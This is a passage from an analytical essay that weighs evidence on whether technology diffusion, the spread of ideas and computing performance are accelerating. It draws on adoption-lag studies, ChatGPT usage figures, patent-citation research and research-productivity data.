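Missing records can also make the decline in lags look smaller than it was. Comin and Hobijn point out that data on older technologies are often lacking for poor countries, where these technologies probably arrived latest. Leaving those cases out makes the lags for older technologies look too short.

The invention dates are a bigger problem, as they were for household products. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell at Bell Labs in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973. But they date each recent mobile network from its public launch, which leaves out the years of development. Mobile phones, dated from 1973, have an average lag of 14 years, while second-generation (2G) networks, dated from their Finnish launch in 1991, have an average lag of eight years.

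The mix of technologies also changed. Fink and colleagues' list has no digital technologies from before 1950 and six from after. Separating the digital technologies from the rest shows how much of the fall comes from this change in the mix.

| Technologies | Number | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Invented 1900–1949, none digital | 6 | 40 |
| Invented from 1950, not digital | 7 | 25 |
| Invented from 1950, digital | 6 | 9 |

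Lags still shortened outside the digital sector, though by less. The average of 25 years covers a wide range, from 13 years for heart surgery to 56 for solar power. The usable estimates for transplants and heart surgery cover only 16 to 24 countries each, so they are weak evidence of when these operations reached most of the world.

### Technologies that still spread slowly

Solar power's 56-year lag is longer than the telephone's 51 years or electricity's 49. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* gives other examples of clean technologies that took decades to reach 1% of their market. Nuclear power reached that share within 20 years in France. Direct reduced iron, which steelmakers produce from ore without melting it in a blast furnace, took 60 years.

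Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval. Breeders have to adapt them to local soil, climate and pests, and a faster Internet connection doesn't shorten the growing seasons this takes. Once the crops are approved, farmers can adopt them quickly. In the United States, modified varieties took up 80% of the land planted with cotton within about ten years. South Africa reached the same share in five, partly because its approval process was simpler. Measuring only the time from approval to widespread planting would therefore leave out most of the delay.

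WIPO attributes differences like these to how much capital a technology needs, how easily people can install it in small units, how governments regulate it and whether it can use existing infrastructure. By its account, the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, whereas ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. The cables, phones and computers that made this possible had taken much longer to spread, and none of that time counts towards ChatGPT's lag.

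### Rich countries pulled ahead in use

Adoption lags converged, but the gap in intensity of use was wider for newer technologies. Comin and Mestieri estimate that non-Western countries use technologies at an average of 47% of the Western intensity, after adjusting for differences in income and labour costs. On the fitted trend, non-Western intensity falls from about 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to about 24% for one invented in 1983.

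Countries' use of a single technology can converge even while the final gaps widen from one technology to the next. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that use of a typical technology converged by 4% a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones. But a country that receives cars late, as in the earlier example, will catch up quickly for a while and may then settle far below the leaders.

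Comin and Mestieri checked whether their assumptions had created the divergence. It remained when they let demand rise more than in proportion to income, when they let the curves bend differently in different countries, and when they left out the years in which a newer technology was replacing an old one, as the telephone replaced the telegraph. In the smallest estimate, relative intensity fell by 0.37% for each later year of invention, compared with 0.50% in their main results.

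If Comin and Mestieri's model is right, this divergence in use mattered a great deal for incomes. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. They put their estimates of adoption lags and intensity of use into a model of economic growth, which reproduced about three quarters of this widening. When they held intensity at its pre-industrial level, the relative incomes of 2000 almost matched those of 1820. The simulation can't show why use diverged, and poverty or bad government may have held back both technology and income. But the results suggest that the date a technology arrives is a poor guide to how much it changes an economy.

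Fink and colleagues think the gap between developing and advanced economies has recently started to close. In their data, developing economies use technologies at 53% of the advanced-economy level on average, but at 110% for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. They describe this as leapfrogging, in which countries with few landlines went straight to mobile networks.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the figures for these networks measure how many people live within range of a signal. Someone who lives near a mast but has never owned a phone counts the same as someone who watches videos on a phone all day. Coverage also cannot exceed 100%, so once networks reach nearly everyone in both rich and poor countries, the measured gap disappears, however differently people use their phones.

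The results are less encouraging for technologies that Fink and colleagues measure in other ways. Relative intensity is about 50% for personal computers, 44% for the Internet and 43% for mobile phones. New gaps can also open as old ones close. WIPO reports that in 2023, 74% of Europeans had access to fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, compared with 12% of Africans.

### How many people use ChatGPT

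The best figures for ChatGPT's growth come from OpenAI. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) lists most of ChatGPT's milestones, starting with a million sign-ups in the five days after launch. According to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, gave the latest total in the table at an event on 2 November 2026.

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
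| August 2024 | 200 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| July 2026 | 1 billion |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion |

Between August 2024 and October 2025, the number of ChatGPT users doubled every seven months. Over the next 13 months it grew by half, a doubling time of about 22 months. OpenAI had meant to reach a billion users by the end of 2025 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*), but got there seven months late. Growth then picked up, and ChatGPT gained as many users between the end of July and early November 2026 as in the previous nine months. Some slowing was inevitable, since doubling every seven months would have given ChatGPT more users than there are people by the end of 2027.

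Fink and colleagues say that ChatGPT attracted roughly 500 million unique users a month by mid-2023, several times OpenAI's figure for weekly users that November. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many people use a service once a month but not every week, and web traffic estimates can count someone with a phone and a laptop twice.

Comparisons with earlier services depend on the starting date. Facebook took six years to reach a billion users according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), but eight and a half according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Facebook opened to students at Harvard in 2004 and to the general public in 2006, so both figures can be right. ChatGPT was faster by either figure, but it started when far more people were online, so a billion users was a smaller share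 of those who could have signed up.

ChatGPT's weekly user count includes people who ask one question and people who work with it all day. Paying for it is a rough sign of heavier use. More than 100 million people were paying in early December 2026, or about one in twelve weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

The gap between countries also moved from when a technology arrives to how much people use it. Fink and colleagues report that the United States produced more than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic at launch, about 25% a month later and around 20% once the share settled. The adoption lag had practically vanished. But Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so the average American still produced nearly six times as much traffic as the average person elsewhere.

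### How much Americans use generative AI

The most detailed evidence on depth of use comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 per wave. Bick, Blandin and colleagues report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that 62% of respondents used generative AI in May 2026, and 45% of those with jobs used it for work. These figures may be slightly low, because people don't always notice AI built into other software products.

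Adoption of generative AI has grown by about ten percentage points a year throughout the survey period. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that it rose ten points in a year to reach 54.6% in August 2025. It rose another seven points in the following nine months.

This pace is not exceptional for a successful product. If everyone eventually uses generative AI, a logistic curve through the figures for August 2024 and May 2026 would take about 11 years to climb from 10% to 90%. If the ceiling is 80% of adults, the climb would take just under eight years. American household products around 1980 took about seven. The start, however, was exceptional. Nearly half of working-age adults were using generative AI 21 months after ChatGPT's launch, and a curve with the later slope would have taken many years to reach that share.

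Use of generative AI at work is still shallow. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, gives three measures from the same survey.

| Measure | Late 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which workers used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
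| Share of all work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Workers used generative AI in about one working hour in sixteen. Weekly users grew by 39% and hours of use by 54%, so most of the growth in hours seems to have come from more people using AI rather than from each person using it for longer. The comparison is rough because the first figure for users dates from a quarter earlier than the others. Bick and colleagues also find that average weekly hours among people who use AI at work have stayed flat since late 2024. Workers estimated the hours saved themselves, and whether those savings raise output is a separate question.

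Gallup found a similar gap between trying AI and using it regularly. By February 2026, half of American employees used AI at work at least occasionally, but only 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. The previous autumn, 12% used it every day (Fortune, 2026).

However, time is becoming a less reliable measure of how deeply people use AI. According to Bick and colleagues' notes to the data, the survey asks how long people spend actively using AI, in broad bands such as "15 minutes to 1 hour". Someone who spends ten minutes instructing an AI agent and leaves it to work for six hours adds only ten minutes to the total. As agents take on longer tasks, hours of active use could stay flat while AI does much more of the work.

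### Which jobs and which firms

Bick and colleagues showed respondents the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which of those they used AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI, but the share exceeded 70% in only about one occupation in six and for no single task.

Computer and information research scientists had the highest rate of any occupation, at 87%, and people who look after animals had the lowest, at 5%. Workers used AI most for reading technical documents and preparing research reports (61% each). Nobody in the survey used it for driving trucks or collecting samples from patients.

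These differences are only partly due to what AI can do. Other researchers have scored tasks and occupations by how much AI might affect them, and the scores account for between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the method. People with more freedom over how they work tend to use AI more than the scores predict. Office and administrative staff use it less than predicted, perhaps because fewer of them have the necessary computer skills or because of rules about private data, which a more capable model would not by itself remove.

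Use may deepen as people gain experience. Bick and colleagues found that workers who used AI for one task were more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that people must first learn to use AI where the benefit is obvious, and can then try it elsewhere with little effort. If so, the number of users would rise before the depth of use. Average weekly hours of use have not yet risen, though new and inexperienced users may be pulling the average down.

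Surveys of firms give very different figures for AI adoption depending on how they count it. About 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The rate had risen by 68% in the year to September, before the bureau changed its method. A survey of senior managers, summarized by futureproof.work, found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, and 54% at firms using large language models.

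Firm size can account for a gap this large. If 18 firms in 100 employ 50 people each and the other 82 employ three each, the 18 firms employ about 79% of the workers. The two surveys also asked different people different questions. Neither figure measures how many employees use AI themselves. About 41% did in November 2025, so many people at firms with AI were not using it.

Among firms that have AI, the gap between the heaviest users and typical firms is widening. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of its business customers by usage generate 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. A large ratio is unsurprising, since OpenAI picked the top group by usage, but the ratio has been growing. Tokens are also a rough measure, because a long answer may be worth no more than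 a short one. Similarly, Comin and Mestieri found that nearly all countries eventually received a given technology, but some came to use it far more than others.

### Comparison with the personal computer and the Internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) compared the early growth of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the Internet. They measured each technology's growth from the release of its first mass-market product, which for generative AI was ChatGPT. Generative AI spread faster overall than the other two, but at work it spread about as fast as the personal computer. The comparison is more careful than most because they worded their questions to match a government survey that asked about computer use from 1984 to 2003.

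As with household products, the starting dates matter, because counting from the first product of any kind would lengthen the histories of both the personal computer and generative AI.

A more serious difficulty is that adopting a new technology took much more money and effort in the 1980s. A family that wanted a computer had to spend much of a month's income or more, find room for the machine and learn to type commands. An early Internet user needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. Anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free within a minute and never open it again. We would expect this difference to make adoption faster even if people wanted generative AI no more than they had wanted computers.

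The number of people who try generative AI is more fairly compared with the number who used an Internet service such as Facebook, which was also free and ran on devices people already owned. The number of subscribers is a better comparison for computer purchases because subscribing takes more commitment than trying a free service, although a subscriber can cancel after a month.

At work, generative AI spread only about as fast as the personal computer had. An employer in the 1980s had to buy a computer for each desk, while many employees in 2024 could open a chatbot on the computer already there. If equipment had been the main obstacle, generative AI should have spread much faster. The similar pace suggests that other obstacles, such as learning what the tool is good for and reorganizing work, have not shrunk nearly as much as the cost of access.

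## How fast ideas spread

Ideas need no factory or wiring, so they could in principle spread much faster than products. To Vinge, the time an idea took to reach general awareness seemed to have fallen from decades in the mid-1960s to eighteen months in 1993. If "decades" means 20 years, that time halved every seven or eight years, slightly faster than Kurzweil's figure of ten years. Nobody can measure general awareness directly, but researchers have measured how soon authors write about an invention, how soon other inventors build on it, how soon inventors use a scientific discovery, and how soon the public moves on to something else.

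### Inventions in books

In *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books*, Michel, Shen and colleagues (2011) tracked the names of 154 inventions in about 5.2 million books, roughly 4% of all those ever published. For each year, they divided the number of times a name appeared by the total number of words in that year's books, and compared this frequency with its peak. They grouped the inventions by date and took the median of each group. They defined widespread impact as the point when the frequency of an invention's name passed 25% of its peak.

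| Period of invention | Years from invention to 25% of peak |
|---|---|
| 1800–1840 | Over 66 |
| 1840–1880 | 50 |
| 1880–1920 | 27 |

Between the middle of the earliest period and the middle of the latest, the interval halved about every 60 years, a far slower change than the one Vinge described. The decline sped up, from about a quarter between the first two groups to almost half between the last two, but three groups are too few to establish a trend in the rate of decline. The newest inventions in the table were also 45 years old in 1965, when Vinge's comparison starts.

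Truncation could have made the later inventions look faster, because a name that is still becoming more common has not yet reached its true peak. Michel and colleagues' online supplement (2010) describes two checks. The great majority of the inventions were well past their peaks, and the result held when the researchers compared early and late nineteenth-century inventions over exactly 100 years each. They could not rule out a bias from their source, a Wikipedia timeline that may omit old inventions that caught on quickly and then vanished. Such omissions would make the early nineteenth century look slower than it was.

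The mix of books is also a problem. The collection grows from 60 million words for 1800 to 1.4 billion for 1900 and 8 billion for 2000. Dividing by the total number of words corrects for this growth, but not for changes in what the books are about. Most came from university libraries and others directly from publishers, so the balance between sermons, novels and engineering manuals may have changed.

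Suppose only technical books mention inventions, and they first mention each one ten years after it is invented. Their share of all words in the collection is 2% until 1840, rises steadily to 20% by 1930 and then stays there. The name of an invention from 1820 appears in 1830 but doesn't reach a quarter of its peak until the share reaches 5% in 1855, 35 years after the invention. The name of an invention from 1900 reaches a quarter of its peak as soon as it appears, after ten years. The measured interval has fallen by more than two thirds, although technical authors were no quicker to write about the later invention.

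Names also change. Michel and colleagues point out that authors wrote about "the Great War" long before "World War I" became the usual term, so counting only the later name would suggest that people took decades to notice the war. For inventions with several names, they used the most common one and dropped the invention if none dominated, so an early invention that first went by another name would seem to spread late. The shortening in the table is large enough that some of it is probably real, but these biases make its size hard to trust.

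### How truncation shortens citation lags

Patents give a more direct record of inventors building on one another's work, because each patent lists related earlier patents. The time until another patent first cites an invention is a rough measure of how quickly knowledge of it spreads, though that time is easy to measure incorrectly.

Suppose inventors file 100 patents every year, and of each year's patents, 40 are first cited after one year, 30 after four years and 30 after ten. The average wait for a first citation is always 4.6 years. But an analyst who averages the first citations made by the end of 2020 for each filing year will find that the wait falls sharply for recent patents, because their slower first citations have not happened yet.

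| Patents filed at the end of | Already cited by the end of 2020 | Average lag so far | Average lag within five years of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 100 | 4.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 2014 | 70 | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 2018 | 40 | 1 year | Too early to measure |

The last column removes the false trend by applying the same five-year limit to every patent.

WIPO (2026) uses this method, counting only first citations within five years of the original filing and omitting the most recent years. The correction may still be incomplete at the end of the series. The data come from an autumn 2025 database, and patent offices normally publish applications about 18 months after filing, so some citations to inventions from 2020 would not yet have been visible. Late citations would be missing more often than early ones, making the 2020 average slightly too short.

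A fixed window can also make the average time to first citation rise when knowledge spreads faster. Suppose the 30 slowest patents in the example start to receive their first citation after four years instead of ten. The average within the window rises from 2.3 years to 2.8, because those patents used to fall outside it and now count as slow ones. WIPO's average leaves out uncited patents in the same way, so interpreting it properly also requires knowing what share of inventions received a citation within five years.

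### Inventors build on foreign work sooner

By WIPO's measure, inventions from the early 1970s were first cited in a patent from another country after an average of about 2.8 years. By 2020 the average was less than two years. WIPO describes this as a halving, which would require an average of 1.4 years. If the 2020 average was only just under two years, it had fallen by about 30%, a rate that would halve it in roughly a century. Even a halving in 50 years would be several times slower than Kurzweil's paradigm shift rate.

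The decline also paused from the mid-2000s to the mid-2010s, when the average stayed at around two years and Chinese inventors were filing many more patents that were not immediately available in English. Speed varied by field. Information and communication technologies were 5% faster than average in 1970 and 15% faster by 2020. Biopharmaceutical inventions were 10% faster in the early 2000s, but the trend reversed in the early 2010s and they became as much as 25% slower. Engines and transport fell slightly further behind the average.

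WIPO attributes most of the long-term decline to better communication, including online patent databases and automatic translation. This is plausible, but the number of people who might cite a patent has also grown. In the background paper for WIPO's chapter, *The changing geography of the international diffusion of technological knowledge*, Miguelez, Pezzoni and colleagues (2026) count 83,494 citations by American inventors to western European patents from 1981 to 1990, and 2.8 million from 2011 to 2020. Among American patents that received any citation, the share cited by Chinese inventors rose from 8% in the 1990s to 64% in the 2010s.

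A patent's first foreign citation tends to come sooner when more foreign inventors work in its field, even if none of them learns of the patent sooner. If a patent receives foreign citations at random, on average one every four years, the average wait for the first is four years. If twice as many foreign inventors work in the field and each cites at the old rate, the average wait falls to two years. Similarly, new desktop computer models appeared more often because there were more makers. WIPO's averages do not separate the effect of more inventors from that of faster communication.

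Some citations also come from patent examiners, who search for earlier inventions to decide how much a new patent should cover. The inventor may never have heard of the work an examiner cites. Better databases could therefore make the first citation appear sooner even if inventors don't learn of earlier work any sooner. Miguelez and colleagues conclude that citations are a flawed measure, though few other records cover so many countries for so long.

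### Whether distance still matters

In 1988 the average wait for a foreign citation was 12% longer than for a domestic one. The gap shrank to about 5% by the early 2010s and had practically disappeared by 2020. WIPO concludes that geography no longer meaningfully slows the flow of knowledge.

WIPO's comparisons between pairs of countries do not fit that conclusion well. From 1970 to 2020, American applicants cited American inventions twice as fast as German or Chinese applicants did, and three times as fast as Japanese or Korean ones. Chinese applicants cited Chinese inventions six times as fast as Americans did. These averages cover five decades, so they may hide recent progress. The two measures also differ, because the time to the first foreign citation depends only on the fastest country and can be short even if inventors in most countries take much longer. The sample also favours inventions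 with foreign appeal, since WIPO includes only those whose owners sought protection outside their home country.

How fast an idea spreads may depend more on people's ability to use it than on their distance from its source. Miguelez and colleagues trace the spread of a new technology from the first patent that combines two technical categories to later patents that reuse the combination. Harvard's 1985 patent on a mouse engineered to develop cancer was the first to combine gene isolation with injecting material into animals. In 1996, Seoul National University patented a diabetic mouse that used the same combination. WIPO reports that American inventors take an average of three years to reuse a combination that originated in India, while Indian inventors take 11 years to reuse it.

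### From scientific paper to patent

Scientific discoveries take much longer to reach inventors. WIPO finds that a scientific article is first cited in a patent about ten years after publication, on average. That average excludes articles that no patent ever cites, which may be most of them.

Distance explains little of this delay. American patents cite American science only 3% sooner than German patents do, and Japanese patents cite it sooner than American ones. Most of the ten years probably goes into turning a finding into something that works. Part of the gap between articles and patents comes from the method, which excludes first citations after five years from the average for patents but not from the average for articles.

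The ten-year figure is an average over articles going back to 1985, so it doesn't show whether the delay has grown or shrunk. WIPO warns that differences in the age of papers also affect comparisons between countries. Foreign patents cite Chinese papers within eight years on average, but take from nine years and four months to more than 13 years to cite American ones. A much larger share of Chinese papers is recent, and a paper from 2018 can't yet have a ten-year delay, which may make Chinese research seem to reach industry faster than it does.

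### How quickly attention moves on

Vinge expected radical ideas to become commonplace, meaning that people would keep using them after the excitement ended. But public attention can also rise and fall quickly with little lasting effect. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) studied how long topics stay popular, starting with hashtags, the labels Twitter users attach to posts.

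"Accelerating dynamics of collective attention" used hourly records of the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter worldwide, which give 438,000 places over a year. In 2013, 25,031 different hashtags shared those places, so each spent an average of 17.5 hours in the top 50. In 2016 there were 36,703, and the average was 11.9 hours. At that rate the time would halve about every five and a half years, a faster decline than Vinge perceived in the time ideas take to spread. However, the trend covers only three years on one platform, and Twitter's users and the way they used hashtags may have changed in that time.

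The most popular hashtags rose and fell more steeply each year, but their average peak stayed about the same. To compare hashtags with other topics, the researchers measured relative gains, the increase from one period to the next divided by the starting level. A hashtag that goes from 1,000 uses one day to 3,000 the next has a relative gain of 2. By this measure, attention also accelerated for Hollywood films over four decades, for phrases in books over a century, and for Google searches and Reddit discussions over shorter periods. The books came from the same Google collection that Michel and colleagues used, so changes in the collection's mix of books could affect this result as well.

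Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of topics that compete for limited attention. In simplified notation, it is

dL/dt = r_p · L · [1 − (r_c/K) · Y − c · S]

L is the amount of new content about a topic, Y is the amount people still remember, and S is the amount of content about competing topics. People produce content at rate r_p and consume it at rate r_c. K sets how much a topic can grow, and c sets how strongly topics compete. A new topic grows because people imitate one another. As Y builds up, people get bored with the topic, and others replace it.

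For a single topic with no competitors and an audience that never forgets, the peak height is K · r_p/(2r_c). If people produce and consume content twice as fast, the height doesn't change, but the topic rises and falls in half the time. The total content about it, 2K/r_c, also halves. When the model included many topics, raising both rates together closely reproduced the changes on Twitter. This shows that more content is enough to explain shorter attention, though other causes could produce the same curves. The model doesn't require topics to be more original or important than before.

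Attention did not speed up everywhere. Patterns of visits to Wikipedia articles hardly changed between 2012 and 2017, and neither did patterns of citations to physics papers over about 25 years. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggest that popularity influences people less when they are looking for knowledge. These two cases are also the closest to the ideas that matter for technology.

Michel and colleagues had found that forgetting sped up over a longer period. Mentions of the year 1880 in books took 32 years to fall to half their peak, while mentions of 1973 took ten. People also became famous and faded from books faster. Between the early nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, the doubling time for mentions of a newly famous person fell from 8.1 years to 3.3. During the nineteenth century, the time mentions took to halve after their peak fell from 120 years to 71.

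### Scientists cite older work

Larivière, Archambault and Gingras (2007), in *Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature*, studied references from 1900 to 2004 and found that researchers had come to cite older work. In the natural sciences and engineering, the median age of cited work rose from about 4.5 years in 1955 to more than seven in 2004. In medicine it rose from 4.5 to 5.5. Several information scientists had predicted in the 1960s and 1970s that researchers would cite newer and newer papers, as one would expect if new science were replacing old at an ever faster rate.

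The main explanation proposed for the shift toward citing older work is that the number of papers grew more slowly. When the literature grows by 5% a year, half of all papers are less than about 14 years old, compared with about 35 years when it grows by 2%. Researchers who chose papers at random would therefore cite older work as growth slowed, even if their habits and the pace of discovery stayed the same. The world wars had a similar effect, because scientists published less and relied more on pre-war papers.

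Verstak, Acharya and colleagues (2014), in *On the Shoulders of Giants*, found that the trend toward citing older work continued. Work at least ten years old received 36% of citations in 2013, up from about 28% in 1990. The share rose in 231 of 261 subject categories, though it barely changed in engineering and chemistry as a whole. Computer science cites newer work than the other eight broad areas do, but even there the share rose by 39%, to 28%. Martín-Martín, Orduña-Malea and colleagues (2015), in *Reviving the past*, got very similar results from a different data source.

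Slower growth in the literature can't easily explain these later figures, because the number of papers published each year nearly tripled between 1990 and 2013. Larivière and colleagues may have seen a slowdown partly because their database grew only from 3,590 journals in 1979 to 3,718 in 2004. Verstak and colleagues instead credit search engines and digitized archives, which made old papers as easy to find as new ones. They worked for Google, whose search engine would deserve some of that credit, but the timing supports them, since the share of older citations rose twice as much after 2002 as before. Their explanation can't account for the increase in the 1970s, however. They also dispute the sociologist James Evans's 2008 conclusion that researchers cited newer work as journals went online.

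New ideas can spread quickly even when researchers keep citing older work. A physicist can read a paper on the day it appears and still cite it 30 years later. In astronomy, the median age of cited work started to fall in 1991, when physicists began to post papers on a public server before journals printed them. The same happened in nuclear and particle physics a few years later. Faster access to new results seems to have shifted citations in these fields toward newer work, while scientists in most other fields kept using old ideas for longer. On Twitter, by contrast, topics both spread and disappeared faster.

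### Faster spread without faster invention

Ideas can seem to arrive more often even when nobody is inventing faster. Suppose inventors produce one important idea a year. In 1965 each idea takes 20 years to reach the public, so people have just heard of the one from 1945. By 1993 the delay has fallen to eighteen months, and they have heard of everything up to the middle of 1991. About 46 ideas have reached them in those 28 years, or roughly five every three years. Someone who lived through the period would be right that new ideas were reaching them faster. But once the delay stopped falling, they would go back to hearing of one a year.

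Faster spread can also speed up invention, since inventors need to know what others have done. The gain depends on how long the rest of the process takes. If an inventor needs one year to hear of the previous advance and four years to build on it, instant communication shortens the cycle from five years to four and raises the rate of invention by a quarter. Any further increase has to come from shortening the four years of work or from having more people do it.

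## Technical performance, research effort and economic growth

Products and ideas can spread faster even if the technology improves at a constant rate. Computing is the best place to check whether that rate has changed, because the record of how much calculation a dollar buys goes back more than a century. For his 2001 essay, Kurzweil collected the speeds and prices of 49 calculators and computers. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. In his talk for Edge, he put the latest doubling time at under a year.

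Kurzweil added that computing took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second for $1,000, and that by 2001 it was adding as much every day. Steady doubling produces the same effect, so only a shrinking doubling time shows that improvement is speeding up. *What Next?*, which set out research goals for computing in 1999, points out that when storage doubles every 18 months, each 18 months adds as much as all the years before.

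### Computing per dollar since 2001

The doubling time has not kept shrinking. Kurzweil's later figure of an 11,200-fold gain per dollar between 2005 and 2024 implies one doubling every 17 months. Doubling every year would have given a 524,000-fold gain over the same period. If the doubling time had followed a straight line through his three earlier values, it would have reached zero around 2010.

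Other measures also show rapid but not accelerating progress. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. This must be a continuously compounded rate, because a 53% drop each year would have reduced the cost by a factor of 10²⁴, far more than his chart shows. At the compounded rate, costs halved about every 16 months. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors, the type of chip that trains most AI models. Between 2006 and 2021, calculations per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or every two years for the chips that AI researchers used.

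Growth in the speed of the fastest supercomputers has slowed too. Nordhaus reported that their speed grew by 82% a year from 2007 to 2016. He expected them to reach a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations a second by 2017, though the growth rate he reported implies 2020. In 2022, Frontier, in Tennessee, became the first machine on the public rankings to reach that speed.

Nvidia's latest AI chips may have improved faster. Speed per chip on four-bit calculations rose fivefold in 22 months, but that figure doesn't account for price. If the new chip cost twice as much, calculations per dollar would have doubled about every 17 months, the same as Kurzweil's average since 2005.

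### Six measures of information technology

Over a longer period, though, the doubling time did shrink. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested storage capacity, cable bandwidth and computer speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six data series start in the nineteenth century. They used only record-setting results, so that an ordinary machine would not look like a decline in performance.

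They fitted a family of curves in which the doubling time is approximately

0.69 · |λ| · (T − t)

where t is the current year and T is the year in which performance would become infinite. The number λ is negative for these hyperbolic curves and zero for an ordinary exponential. If λ is −0.05 and T is 60 years away, performance doubles in about two years. Thirty years later it doubles in about one.

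In all six cases λ was significantly below zero, so Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant doubling time. The margins of error were too wide for them to say when performance would become infinite. They also stressed that infinity in an equation is different from the Singularity that Vinge and Kurzweil describe.

Besides the hyperbola, Nagy and colleagues tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a "piecewise" exponential, which has one constant doubling time up to some year and a shorter one afterwards. They compared the curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The piecewise curve scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four, but the differences were too small to show which curve was best.

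The choice matters for forecasts. Suppose computers doubled in speed every ten years until 1945 and every two years since. A test on the whole record would correctly reject a constant doubling time, even though the doubling time had not changed since 1945. Nordhaus did find a major break in computing around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues did not think their breakpoints marked technological revolutions, and warned that a curve with one unexplained break will probably forecast badly, since another break could come at any time. They were also wary of curves fitted to data the forecaster has already seen. The price-performance figures since 2005 are a fairer test, and they fit a single past speed-up better than a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

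### Slower technologies

Computing is also unusual in how quickly it improves. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses patent records to estimate how quickly 1,757 technologies improve. The rates range from about 2% a year, for some mechanical skin treatments, to more than 200% for some kinds of networked software, and most are below 25%. At 2% a year, performance takes 35 years to double. The method assumes that each technology improves at a constant rate, so it can't show whether any are speeding up.

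A technology can improve exponentially even if it improves slowly. The price of storing a given amount of energy in lithium-ion cells fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018, halving roughly every five years. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes a claim from the book *The Second Machine Age* that batteries have not improved exponentially because they are chemical devices, not digital ones, but whether they have depends on the measure.

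Superexponential improvement outside computing is harder to find. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports one case, an 800-year trend in small arms from bows to modern rifles. The trend appears in a composite measure of a weapon's attributes, but projectile energy follows no simple curve. The study derived the measure's formula from the same historical data, so some of the regularity may come from the choice of formula.

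### Steady progress from growing effort

A steady rate of improvement can also hide a large change in how hard people work for it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb split progress into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number.

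Research effort on computer chips, measured by the research budgets of chip makers and their equipment suppliers, rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, doubling every two years. If 1,000 researchers could double the number in two years at the start, it took 18,000 to do so at the end. Starting from the chips of 2014, the original 1,000 would have needed 36 years for the next doubling.

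Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern almost everywhere they looked.

| Field | Period | Increase in research effort | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Maize yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 9.9% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 3.5% |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 5.1% |

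In medicine, they also compared the years of life patients gained with the number of published clinical trials. Each cancer trial was associated with a gain of more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year by 2006.

One objection is that research productivity falls only because Bloom and colleagues measure it by percentage growth. A chip researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971, so a measure based on absolute gains would show productivity rising steeply. They use percentage growth because many economic models assume that a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate, and they wanted to test that assumption. It is also the right measure for Kurzweil's argument, which is about growth rates. Another objection is that research may get harder within each field while people keep opening new ones. The figures for the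 whole economy include these new fields, which partly addresses this objection.

The results count against Kurzweil's premise that more resources raise the growth rate. In his equations, the growth rate is proportional to spending. If research effort stands in for spending, an 18-fold increase should have cut the doubling time for chips from two years to about six weeks, but it stayed at two years. The added effort sustained exponential growth without raising its rate.

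### If machines do the research

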